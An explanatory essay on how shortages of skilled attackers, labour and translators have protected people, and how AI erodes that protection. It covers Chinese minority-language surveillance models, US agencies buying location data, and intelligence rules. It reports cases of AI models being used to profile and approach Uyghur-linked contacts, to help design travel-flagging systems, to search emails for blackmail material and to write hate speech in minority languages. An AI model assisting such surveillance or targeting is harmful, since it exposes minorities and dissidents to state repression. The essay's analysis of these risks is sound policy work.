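# Harms Held Back by a Shortage of Capable Attackers, and What Happens as AI Removes It

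## How a shortage of capable attackers protects people

Attacker scarcity is the shortage of people with the skill, time or language to carry out harmful acts, such as spying on, robbing or injuring others. Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, an essay from a company that tests how well AI models can hack, gives the example of a 50-person firm that sells software over the internet. Expert intruders rarely bother with such a firm, even if its defences are poor, because they have more valuable targets. A large bank attracts those experts and stays safe only if it can keep them out. Both may go years without a serious breach, but if the number of experts suddenly increased, the firm would lose its protection while the bank would still have its defences.

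The shortage of capable attackers has held back at least five kinds of harm. Police who cannot read a minority's language have trouble monitoring large numbers of its speakers. Agencies that buy data about millions of people need analysts to interpret it. Swindlers do not have time to study each victim, hackers skip small organisations, and most people who might want a biological weapon lack the training to make one, including hands-on practice that text cannot convey. AI models can now do part of this work. People who have relied on the shortage, often without knowing it, therefore need to find out how much protection remains in each case and what could replace it.

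### Skill, labour and language

Skill is the most familiar thing that attackers lack. In 1998 seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The security technologist Bruce Schneier treats the claim as partly bravado in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), but he concludes from it that breaking into systems then required knowledge that few people had. Later, "script kiddies" who understood little about computers ran attack tools that others had written. As the tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. Schneier describes this as a widening gap between skill and ability, and he thinks AI is widening it faster than earlier software did.

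Some attacks take little skill but more labour than criminals can hire. Plenty of people could read through a stranger's email and find something embarrassing, but no criminal could hire enough of them to read a million inboxes. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, conclude that a shortage of trained people, rather than of weak targets, limits the number of cyberattacks. They point to earlier research in which specialists needed about three weeks to turn a software flaw into a working attack and stayed current in their field for only about three years. The ransomware group Conti advertised vacancies that required considerable training, and honest software jobs pay well for many of the same skills. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has counted the criminals or the vulnerable firms, but all of it supports the same conclusion.

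A language barrier can stop even an attacker who has skill and staff. An agency can do little with a recorded phone call if none of its employees understand the language. A swindler who writes clumsy Danish will fool few Danes. Attackers can hire interpreters, but for a small language there may be hardly any, and some of those may refuse to work against their own community.

Most harmful acts need some mixture of these ingredients, and the scarcest one limits how much harm can be done. A police force that acquires good translation software still needs somebody to read the translations. A new capability can therefore seem to change nothing for a while, then change a great deal once the last missing ingredient becomes easy to get.

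Scarcity may also have kept dangerous skills among people less likely to misuse them. Schneier argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because long professional training instils a moral code along with the knowledge. He offers no data, and selection would produce the same pattern, because someone who wants to do harm quickly is unlikely to spend a decade in medical school. Under either explanation, people who get dangerous skills from AI would be closer to a random sample of the population than the people who used to have them.

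### What separates a shortage from a defence

A defence still works when the attacker is competent. A good lock slows down even an experienced burglar, and a rule that two employees must approve every large payment obstructs a fraudster however well he writes. But a shortage of capable attackers does not protect someone whom a capable attacker has already chosen. A threat model is an explicit description of who might attack, what they can do, what they want and what obstacles they face. It may list defences and the shortage of attackers side by side, and the two can seem equally reliable while capable attackers remain few.

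Many organisations have relied on the shortage of capable attackers. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures from 2025 showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such firms tend to spend heavily on security only after a break-in. Their managers appear to have guessed that attackers would not come, or would do little damage. Murphy and Stone accept that the first guess was broadly right about attackers' incentives, but it depended on attackers' priorities, which firms cannot control.

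Cryptographers learned long ago not to count on an attacker's limitations. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs's principle is about what attackers know, so it doesn't directly address how many capable attackers there are. Still, defenders can examine both problems by assuming that the opponent is well informed and skilled and has time to spare, then seeing which protections are left. The bank should still have many, but the 50-person firm may have almost none.

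The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because encryption also protects people by making attacks take more work. An attacker could in principle try every key, but a well-designed cipher takes so much work to break that expertise and extra staff make no practical difference. Hiring an interpreter or a hacker costs only the going rate, which can fall.

### Practical obscurity

American judges and legal scholars came to the idea through privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) made it well known. A CBS news correspondent and a press organisation had asked the FBI for the criminal history of Charles Medico. A state commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime figures. The FBI held such histories, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. Arrests, charges and convictions are mostly public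 record, so the journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose.

The justices disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between the records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The scattered records had what the government's lawyers called practical obscurity, which is privacy that exists because information is laborious to find or combine, though no rule forbids doing so. The Court held that giving a private citizen's rap sheet to a third party would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy under the Freedom of Information Act, and it applied this to all such requests.

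The decision was a narrow victory for privacy. The Court was interpreting one exemption in one statute, and its ruling let the FBI withhold its own compilation. Anyone willing to visit the courthouses could still assemble another, and the tedium of that search was still the main protection for people with old convictions.

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) developed a general theory of this kind of protection. He started from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's account of legal rights, in which a person's right not to suffer an intrusion consists in other people's duty to refrain from it. Surden reasoned that, if so, anything else that reliably makes people refrain, including expense alone, serves much the same function. He used the term "latent structural constraints" for costs that arise from the state of technology and make some conduct too difficult to carry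 out widely. Nobody designed these costs, whereas people use fences and encryption algorithms deliberately to raise the cost of intrusion.

In one of Surden's examples, again from court records, a person looking for a stranger's social security number in a paper file had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through perhaps thousands of pages. Legislators had no need to forbid a search that hardly anyone would do. When courts put searchable documents on public websites, they removed this protection without any legislature having voted to do so. Surden thought policymakers would usually notice such a protection only after it had begun to weaken, because it appears in no statute and causes no disputes while it lasts.

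Surden thought these practical barriers could substitute well for law in some respects. A law threatens a penalty after the act, and people break it when they expect to gain more than they risk, whereas a high enough barrier prevents the act without any need for police. But barriers also block harmless and useful conduct. The labour of searching paper files, for example, deterred historians as well as identity thieves. A law written to replace a lost barrier can be more exact. Barriers can also fail abruptly when technology changes, and Surden considered interests that rest on them alone less durable than those that rest on law.

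Five years later Justice Samuel Alito made a similar observation in the U.S. Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a Jeep, without complying with the terms of their warrant, and followed its driver's movements for four weeks. The majority treated this as a search because the officers had physically intruded on the vehicle. Alito, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the result but thought the tracking mattered far more than the attachment of the device. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Before GPS devices made it cheap, four weeks of constant observation would have required a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which only an unusually important investigation could have justified.

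Alito proposed asking whether the tracking went further than a reasonable person would have anticipated. A weakness of this test is that what people anticipate depends on what they think is feasible. Alito partly conceded this when he acknowledged that the public may come to accept a new intrusion as inevitable. The expectations a court relies on to protect privacy may therefore shrink as tracking gets cheaper. Alito suggested that legislatures might be better placed to draw the line.

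### The arithmetic of an attack

Research on online crime reached the same conclusion by asking why most people who use weak passwords and ignore security advice come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average, not just in some imaginable case. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that an attacker who must spend effort on each victim will look for the few people who have far more to lose than average. This spares nearly everyone because wealth is so concentrated. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

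Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the attacker's reasoning into a simple formula, adapted from earlier work on ransomware:

**value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing the attack**

Preparation here means finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it. Profit per victim is what the attacker expects to collect from each person, minus the cost of collecting it. For someone who wants money, an attack makes sense only if the result is above zero.

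For years, these costs forced attackers to choose between attacking many people and tailoring attacks to a few. Preparation was expensive, so attackers had to spread its cost over many victims, and paying people to study each one would have used up the profit per victim. Criminals therefore did the same crude thing to everyone, such as encrypting all the files on every machine they reached and demanding payment to unlock them. They tailored attacks only to the rare target rich enough to repay months of skilled work. The same split separates mass phishing emails, which anyone may receive, from spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one person and writes a message to deceive them.

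The shortage also explains why attackers mostly ignored obscure software. Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, while an attacker can gain only a thousandth as much from it.

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when preparing an attack gets cheaper. Suppose a specialised program has 1,000 users and an attacker could make $20 from each, or $20,000 in all.

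| Cost of preparing the attack | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| $21,000 | −$1,000 |
| $19,000 | +$1,000 |
| $5,000 | +$15,000 |

No rational thief would attempt the attack at a cost of $50,000. Between the top two rows the cost falls by $29,000, more than half, but users notice nothing because the attack still loses money. A further fall of $2,000 makes it profitable, even though nobody has weakened the program and its users have behaved no differently. This is one way to understand why Surden expected protections of this kind to fail suddenly even when technology improves gradually, since the cost can fall steadily while the decision to attack changes at a single point. A security team that waits for a rise in attacks before acting would have had no warning during the first $29,000 of the decline.

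Attackers may still pass over a target with a positive value if another is worth more. Suppose a popular program has a million users, also worth $20 each, and costs $1 million to attack, leaving a profit of $19 million. An expert with time for only one project would choose it over the specialised program, even in the bottom row of the table. Irregular's 50-person firm seems to be protected in the same way, since breaking into it might well be profitable, but other attacks are more profitable. Such a firm becomes exposed when attacking it is profitable and there is enough labour to attack it as well as the more valuable targets. Cheaper expertise helps make the attack profitable, and software that can run in many copies at once supplies the labour.

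The formula has no term for the fear of prison, which Murphy and Stone think prevents attacks that would otherwise be profitable. Carlini and colleagues also apply it only to thieves. Governments and ideologues attack for other reasons, and a state that wants one dissident's messages does not need the operation to make a profit. But a secret police force still has a budget and a limited number of officers, so it can watch more people if watching each one takes less money and labour.

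### Why one model can supply all three

Capability scaling is the growth in what general-purpose AI models can do as developers train them with more computing power and data. It affects attacker scarcity because general-purpose models can relieve several shortages at once. Earlier tools each relieved one: a script kiddie's program supplied one kind of hacking skill, and translation software handled language. A large language model learns from a huge amount of text, including computer code, technical writing and many languages, so one round of training can improve it at all of them. Because it is software, its owner can also run thousands of copies, which supplies labour. Carlini and colleagues describe the result as turning intelligence into a commodity. In one of their demonstrations, they had a model search the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron for blackmail material.

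Models' skill has improved fastest. In 2025 the same researchers judged that models could not yet match human experts at finding flaws in software. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model on April 7, 2026, Claude Mythos, that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Labour has also become cheaper. Carlini and colleagues cite 9-fold to 900-fold falls in the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance. Mistakes matter less than they would in most jobs. If a model fails in one attempt out of ten, an error rate that a hospital could not tolerate in its software, a thief working through a long list of victims loses about a tenth of the takings.

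Still, AI does not supply every skill equally well. Models are weaker in languages with little written material to learn from, and they cannot do physical lab work. Where they do help, they can make up for expertise the attacker lacks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) spent a year investigating how attackers used AI in real operations. They concluded in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the cases challenge the assumption that technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk somebody poses.

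## Mongolian on WeChat in 2020, and the minority-language models China has built since

In 2020 the authorities in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, announced that schools would stop teaching in Mongolian. Ethnic Mongolians, about 18% of the region's population, feared losing one of the last things that marked them out as a people. The news and plans to resist spread on WeChat, China's largest messaging service, and thousands of parents soon marched through the regional capital. Protests of any size are very rare in China, partly because the state watches online conversation in Mandarin closely enough to stop people from organising them. The news site Coda Story reported that the Mongolian parents could organise more freely because monitoring software had trouble with their language.

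Many of the parents' messages happened to be hard to monitor because they contained no text that a computer could search. Typing Mongolian on WeChat is awkward, so people often sent screenshots of the script and long voice messages instead. Soyonbo Borjgin, a local journalist who covered the protests, said the app's algorithms could not interpret the images. The police's translators had far more messages than they could read.

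The language protected the protesters only while they were planning. Police did not need to know Mongolian to see a crowd in the street, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, the government responded to the protests and boycotts by purging ethnic Mongolian officials whom it thought insufficiently committed to the new policy. The claim that language made the difference also rests largely on Borjgin's account. People in China protested against Covid restrictions in 2022 even though the state could read Mandarin, so monitoring does not rule out a large protest, though it probably makes one much harder to arrange.

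### Why software could not read Mongolian

Computers exchange text using Unicode, a standard that assigns a number to each character in most of the world's writing systems. According to Coda Story, Unicode's designers encoded the Mongolian script so sloppily that the result is barely usable. Mongolian speakers therefore type with a jumble of programs, many of them incompatible with one another.

This inconveniences users, but it is a bigger problem for censors. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how Chinese platforms check typed text, words extracted from images, and transcripts of speech against lists of banned words. Each check depends on a tool that turns the message into standard text. The police had no such tools for Mongolian in 2020, so they had to rely on people.

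AI researchers call a language "low-resource" when it has too little digital text or speech for language technology to work well. All but about 60 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages fall into this group. Developers have little commercial reason to fill the gap. Chinese government figures cited by Ryan and colleagues show 12 million Uyghurs in the country, 6 million each of Tibetans and Mongolians, and 1.7 million people of Korean descent. Together they amount to less than 2% of 1.4 billion people, and not all of them speak or read their group's language, in part because schools have reduced or ended teaching in it. (Korean is a special case, since South Korea gives developers a large market for Korean software.)

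Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Coda Story that when companies do add a small language, they tend to congratulate themselves and move on. Chinese developers have behaved much like foreign ones. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) notes that the developers of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, tested it on Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, but not on China's own minority languages.

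### A customer that does not need a profit

A Uyghur model would have too few users to repay a company the cost of building it, much as obscure software had too few users to repay criminals the cost of preparing an attack. A government can pay that cost anyway. In 2019 and 2020 a Chinese state translation bureau developed speech recognition and translation software for seven minority languages, including Mongolian, Tibetan and Uyghur. An official said at the time that the software would build bridges between cultures. In June 2025 the Communist Party committee and city government in Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, announced a project to develop Tibetan-language models, partly to support "long-term stability". Three months later the Tibet branch of the state-owned operator China Mobile advertised for a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto servers with Chinese-made chips.

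Borjgin found a similar project for the script that WeChat had been unable to handle. Researchers at Inner Mongolia University were training a system to read images of Mongolian text, using material printed when the language still had state support. The lead researcher told him that the state was funding the work, and Borjgin concluded that it was in effect a security project. State funding alone is weak evidence for that, because governments also pay to digitise languages for libraries and schools.

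Researchers at Minzu University in Beijing have been more explicit about what their work is for. In 2023 China's Ministry of Education set up the National Key Laboratory of Ethnic Language Intelligent Analysis and Security Governance at the university. Ryan and colleagues found that the laboratory develops large language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and that one of its main research areas is using them to analyse public opinion. The laboratory warns on its website of people "with ulterior motives" who spread false information on WeChat and similar services to undermine ethnic unity. Its researchers collect posts and analyse their text, pictures, emoticons and videos. They want to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that identifies topics, tracks how they spread, gauges the feeling behind them and issues early warnings. If it worked as described, the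 platform would cover the kind of screenshots that Mongolian parents exchanged in 2020.

A second centre at the university has received state money for related work, including projects to detect and track online topics across Tibetan and Chinese and to gather and analyse public opinion across Mongolian and Chinese. Six regional universities in Xinjiang, Qinghai, Inner Mongolia and Guangxi share language data with the laboratory, which helps with the shortages of both text and customers.

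The laboratory's plans extend to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure and trade. Ryan and colleagues observe that the laboratory hardly distinguishes between speakers in China's minority regions and speakers elsewhere. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, India and Nepal have Tibetan-speaking communities, and 13 million people speak Kazakh in Kazakhstan, against almost 2 million ethnic Kazakhs in China. (The study's figure for Mongolian, 2.8 million speakers in China and Mongolia combined, looks too low, since Mongolia alone has more than 3 million people.) In a 2022 white paper, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence complained that language barriers were holding back counterterrorism, intelligence and the analysis of public opinion in neighbouring countries. A model that can read Uyghur posts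 from Xinjiang can read posts from Istanbul with little extra work, so emigrants may lose the protection they thought distance gave them.

This evidence establishes what the researchers intend and who pays them, but it is harder to tell how much of their work succeeds. Ryan and colleagues call their evidence "necessarily partial" because China's information environment is closed, and they write that the state is developing such systems and in some cases already testing them. A laboratory that depends on government grants also has a motive to promise whatever the security services want. In a March 2026 interview with CIVICUS, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Fergus Ryan went somewhat further than the published study supports. He said that China views these languages as a security vulnerability, and he described the platforms as though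 they were already scanning Tibetan and Uyghur messages.

Purchasing records are better evidence of what the authorities use. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, Kondi (2026) used government and corporate records to map the supply of digital surveillance equipment to Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found the same basic architecture in all four. These records confirm that the state is buying surveillance technology across the minority regions, but they don't prove that the products can process Tibetan.

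### How well the models read

The published tests cover general-purpose models, not the Minzu laboratory's own, and the results in early 2025 were poor. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *TLUE*, a benchmark of Tibetan comprehension, that most models scored below random guessing. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* tested an easier task, naming the language of a passage. Most models recognised at least 75% of the Tibetan and Mongolian passages, but most failed on Uyghur and all did badly on Kazakh. This may be because Tibetan and Mongolian have distinctive scripts, whereas Uyghur and Kazakh in China both use forms of the Arabic alphabet. Chinese models did no better than Western ones.

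In *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models more broadly, using 24,663 items in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. The researchers work at Minzu University, some of them apparently in a branch of the second centre that ASPI described, and they present the benchmark as a way to narrow the digital divide. The table gives scores out of 100 on basic tasks such as classifying texts, understanding a passage and translating.

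| Model | Tibetan | Mongolian | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 71 | 65 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 66 | 43 | 65 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 60 | 30 | 67 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 52 | 39 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 48 | 28 | 48 |
| Average of all 14 | 44 | 32 | 47 |

Mongolian is still the hardest of the three languages, but one Google model scored 65 in it. Google has no obvious market among readers of the traditional Mongolian script, so the ability is probably a by-product of training a stronger general model. That weakens the argument that small languages will stay protected unless somebody pays to build models for them. The models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

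The models did worse on questions about cultural subjects such as history, folklore and traditional medicine. Their average score in Mongolian fell to 20, and even Gemini scored only 48. This matters for surveillance because people often discuss politics through allusion, and a model can translate every word of a message about a folk hero but miss its political meaning.

Li and colleagues tested only written text, so their scores do not cover voice messages. However, their method shows that screenshots protect users less than they once did. The team turned printed exam materials into data using existing software that reads printed Mongolian, Tibetan and Uyghur, then had experts correct its mistakes. The Uyghur tool comes from iFlyTek, which Ryan and colleagues identify as a major supplier of AI to China's police, courts and prisons.

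The government now has a stronger reason to want such tools. Since July 2026, a law on "ethnic unity" has required schools to use Mandarin as the basic language of instruction and platforms to delete and report content that undermines unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that AI cannot yet police minority languages as well as many observers assume. The models Lopez tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. He also found signs that the state was making progress with language data, but that this progress was not reaching commercial models. His test is indirect, since a model that fails to refuse a request in Mongolian may still be able to sort Mongolian messages by subject, but it does suggest that developers have paid these languages little attention.

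A mediocre model can be useful for monitoring because it only has to select messages for people to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a region send a million messages a day, 1,000 of them about a protest, and that police translators can read 11,000. If the translators picked messages at random, they would find about 11 of the protest messages. Now suppose a model flags 70% of the protest messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The translators would have time to read everything it flagged, 700 protest messages and 9,990 false alarms, so they would find 700 instead of 11. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, they could read only about a ninth of the flagged messages, but they would still find around 77 about the protest. A model whose benchmark scores look too low for translation may therefore be good enough for a censor who already employs a few translators.

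### The people who still do the reading

Chinese companies still employ censors who know minority languages. Ryan and colleagues examined a sample of 100 job advertisements for content reviewers from 2025 and found some that asked for minority languages, including one that asked for both Tibetan and Uyghur. The usual salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low for office work in a Chinese city. Employers wanted reviewers for their political judgement as well as their languages, because software is poor at recognising satire, coded references and changes in what the party considers sensitive. Many of the advertisements also asked reviewers to report the software's mistakes to the engineers, so Uyghur-speaking censors may be helping to train a system that will need fewer of them.

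Reviewers are only one part of a surveillance system that has long depended on human effort, some of it half-hearted. In 2018 Human Rights Watch judged China's mass surveillance "more fearsome in theory than in practice". The authorities had incomplete data and systems from different companies that did not work together. In Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, the government mobilised 1.1 million officials to stay with Muslim families and monitor them, roughly one for every 12 of the region's 13 million Muslims. Local officials reported working from early morning until midnight to keep the data coming in. One woman who was supposed to be under house arrest said her minders photographed her doing various things around the house, went home, and later sent in the pictures as though they had taken them on different days. These weaknesses gave some people room to evade the crackdown, though it was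 still harsh.

AI can take over much of the reading and report-writing that wore these officials out. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) lists the Tibetan government in exile and two Tibetan advocacy groups among the targets of the operations that Anthropic disclosed. But the number of investigations is a poor measure of their quality. Writing reports quickly does not correct bad data, and officials who once faked photographs for their superiors could presumably fake reports even faster with AI.

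In another case, a Chinese-speaking operator who knew no Arabic used Claude, Anthropic's model, to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. Claude wrote messages in the regional dialect and translated replies as they arrived. It also turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into structured records in Chinese, including profiles of people whom money trouble or separation from family might make easier to recruit. Anthropic banned the accounts and judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude replaced an Arabic interpreter. Because Arabic has vast amounts of digital text, the case is little evidence of what models can do in Uyghur or Mongolian, but it shows how an operator can reach members of a minority through their neighbours' language.

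OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes more tentative uses. One user, probably connected to a government entity, asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and flag travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used the system. Another user asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia and received only public information, which did not include their names. OpenAI thought the accounts reflected individuals' use of ChatGPT, not adoption by whole institutions. AI companies can see only what happens on their own services, so they would not detect an agency running a Chinese model on its own computers.

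### Keeping a language alive or keeping it private

Speakers of small languages have reasons to want software that also makes them easier to monitor. Borjgin envied Tibetans and Uyghurs, who could type a question into a search engine in their own script and get an answer in a second. Mongolians who grow up in cities find so little online in their language that they drift towards Mandarin. Borjgin expected the state to use better Mongolian-language software against dissent, but he told Coda Story, "I think the tradeoff is okay for me," because he thought a language that existed only in printed books would die.

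Michael Running Wolf, who founded an initiative to build AI for Indigenous languages, is less worried about the risk. He grew up with Cheyenne, which is in danger of extinction, like nearly all Indigenous American languages. He hopes machine translation can make up for the lack of teachers and course materials. He calls surveillance "a problem of success", since an intelligence agency would need translation software only if a language had many speakers. Indigenous basketball teams in the Dakotas call their plays in Lakota, and Running Wolf thinks it is good that some of their opponents have begun learning the language to follow them.

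The Cheyenne Nation does not currently want Running Wolf's systems, which he regards as a healthy response to generations of exploitation. Arzu Geybulla, an Azerbaijani journalist who studies digital censorship, told Coda Story that she was "totally against training the algorithm" even to detect hate speech in Azerbaijani, because the government could use the same ability for censorship. Azerbaijan's government already jails people for what they write online, and she suspects that its surveillance methods are still old-fashioned. She would rather have social media companies hire human moderators.

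Borjgin and Geybulla can both be right, because their governments are in different positions. China is already paying for software that reads Mongolian. Speakers who refused better keyboards and search engines would give up the benefits and probably lose their privacy anyway. Where a government has not paid for such software, a company that builds good tools for a language may be giving the police something they would not have bought themselves.

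The anthropologist Gerald Roche doubts that AI will do much for threatened languages. His article *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* draws on his research among the roughly 8,000 Tibetans who speak Manegacha. The Chinese state provides no schools, books, broadcasts or street signs in the language, and other Tibetans discriminate against its speakers. Roche argues that a state that has deliberately withheld all this will not pay to develop AI for Manegacha, and that software could not end the discrimination anyway. Without such AI, Manegacha may stay hard to monitor for longer than Tibetan or Uyghur, as long as people still speak it.

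## Bought data about Americans and the analysts needed to read it

Unlike the police in Inner Mongolia, who had messages they could not read, American agencies can usually read the data they hold about Americans, but they have long held more of it than their staff could study. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying, which people often confuse. A private detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one who spies on them bugs their house, taps their phone and reports their conversations.

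Surveillance became easy when phones began to record their owners' movements and banks began to record their customers' purchases. Spying still took a lot of labour because somebody had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. A government could search messages for particular words, but Schneier considered this crude and easy to evade. He expected language models to end the dependence on human listeners, since they can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. He acknowledged that they would make mistakes, as people do. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a 2026 essay on his site, treats the change as already under way. Neither essay measures how much of an analyst's work a model can do.

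### What it cost to watch one person

The US Army's domestic intelligence programme during the Vietnam War, CONUS Intel, gives a rough idea of how staffing once limited surveillance. It monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups. According to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a July 2026 analysis on the legal website Just Security, the Army ran about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent. At that rate, keeping a file on everyone in a country of 200 million would have taken three million agents. The ratio is crude, because agents did more than keep files and some files may have held very little, but no plausible correction would have made it possible to keep files on the whole population.

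Justice Alito remarked that four weeks of constant observation once required a large team. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) put a dollar figure on such work. They estimated the cost of secretly tracking one person around a city, valuing an FBI agent's time at about $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
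|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Nearly all of the saving is in labour. A beeper saves only a little, since two agents must still follow it by car, whereas a GPS device takes agents only a few hours to fit and remove. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts find a violation of privacy whenever a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. They admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary.

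Their estimates include the cost of collecting the data but not of reviewing it. If an agent at $50 an hour spent an hour a day reviewing a suspect's phone locations, the review would cost $1,400 over 28 days, while the data could cost as little as $30. On these figures, police in 2014 could afford to collect many more people's locations than they could afford to review.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

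In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's past locations. The Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) to even short location histories, which could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

Federal agencies maintain that these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to produce records, not when it buys them. Without a warrant, agencies therefore buy similar information from data brokers, which collect it from phone apps and other sources. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed to Congress on March 18, 2026, that the bureau buys Americans' data, including location histories (Salon, 2026).

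The Pentagon also acknowledges buying such data but has not revealed how much. Just Security pieced together a partial account from press reports and documents that lawmakers released. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from several consumer apps, one of them a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history.

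The government's argument has some force, since an advertiser or a foreign intelligence service may be able to buy the same records. But the Court in *Carpenter* was concerned with how much location data reveals about a person, and it reveals just as much when an agency pays for it. Congress has considered bills to close the gap but has not passed one. Under a 2024 policy, intelligence agencies are supposed to give extra protection to "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency decides which data qualifies.

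### What a model adds

Intelligence agencies were combining bought data with their own records long before language models. US immigration officers, for example, used a program from the data-analysis company Palantir to link government and commercial databases. Such tools mostly matched names, phone numbers or other identifiers across databases, and analysts first had to sort the information into those categories. A language model can process reports, transcripts and social media posts without that sorting. Analysts can also use it to search by characteristic instead of by name. Just Security gives the examples of asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views or is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally.

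Most bought data is metadata, such as times and places, which in Schneier's terms is material for surveillance. The government's foreign intelligence programmes also gather what people say. Just Security's companion piece, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, describes two legal authorities for this. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the National Security Agency (NSA) target foreigners abroad, nearly 350,000 of them in 2025, and the agency also acquires the messages of Americans in touch with them. The section lapsed in June 2026, but the programme has continued under earlier court approvals. Executive Order 12333 allows bulk collection overseas without a particular target or a judge's involvement. Under one programme, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each recording for 30 days, far more than any staff could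 have listened to.

Several rules that protect Americans in these collections work partly because agencies have too few people to read everything. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official states in writing that it serves an intelligence purpose. When analysts were scarce, much of the material could be deleted before anyone read it. An AI model could review far more of it and draft a justification for keeping each item, and the official could then be signing more justifications than anyone could check.

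Reports also replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to file a request, which the agency logs. A model might work out the name from context without a request. A third rule restricts searches that use an American's name or email address. An analyst could avoid it by asking a model who is organising a protest, because the model can return a name the analyst never typed.

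These are forecasts of how well the rules would work, and the analysis does not document an agency using models in any of these ways. Its author works at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. The government could settle much of the question by publishing what it does, but it has disclosed very little.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

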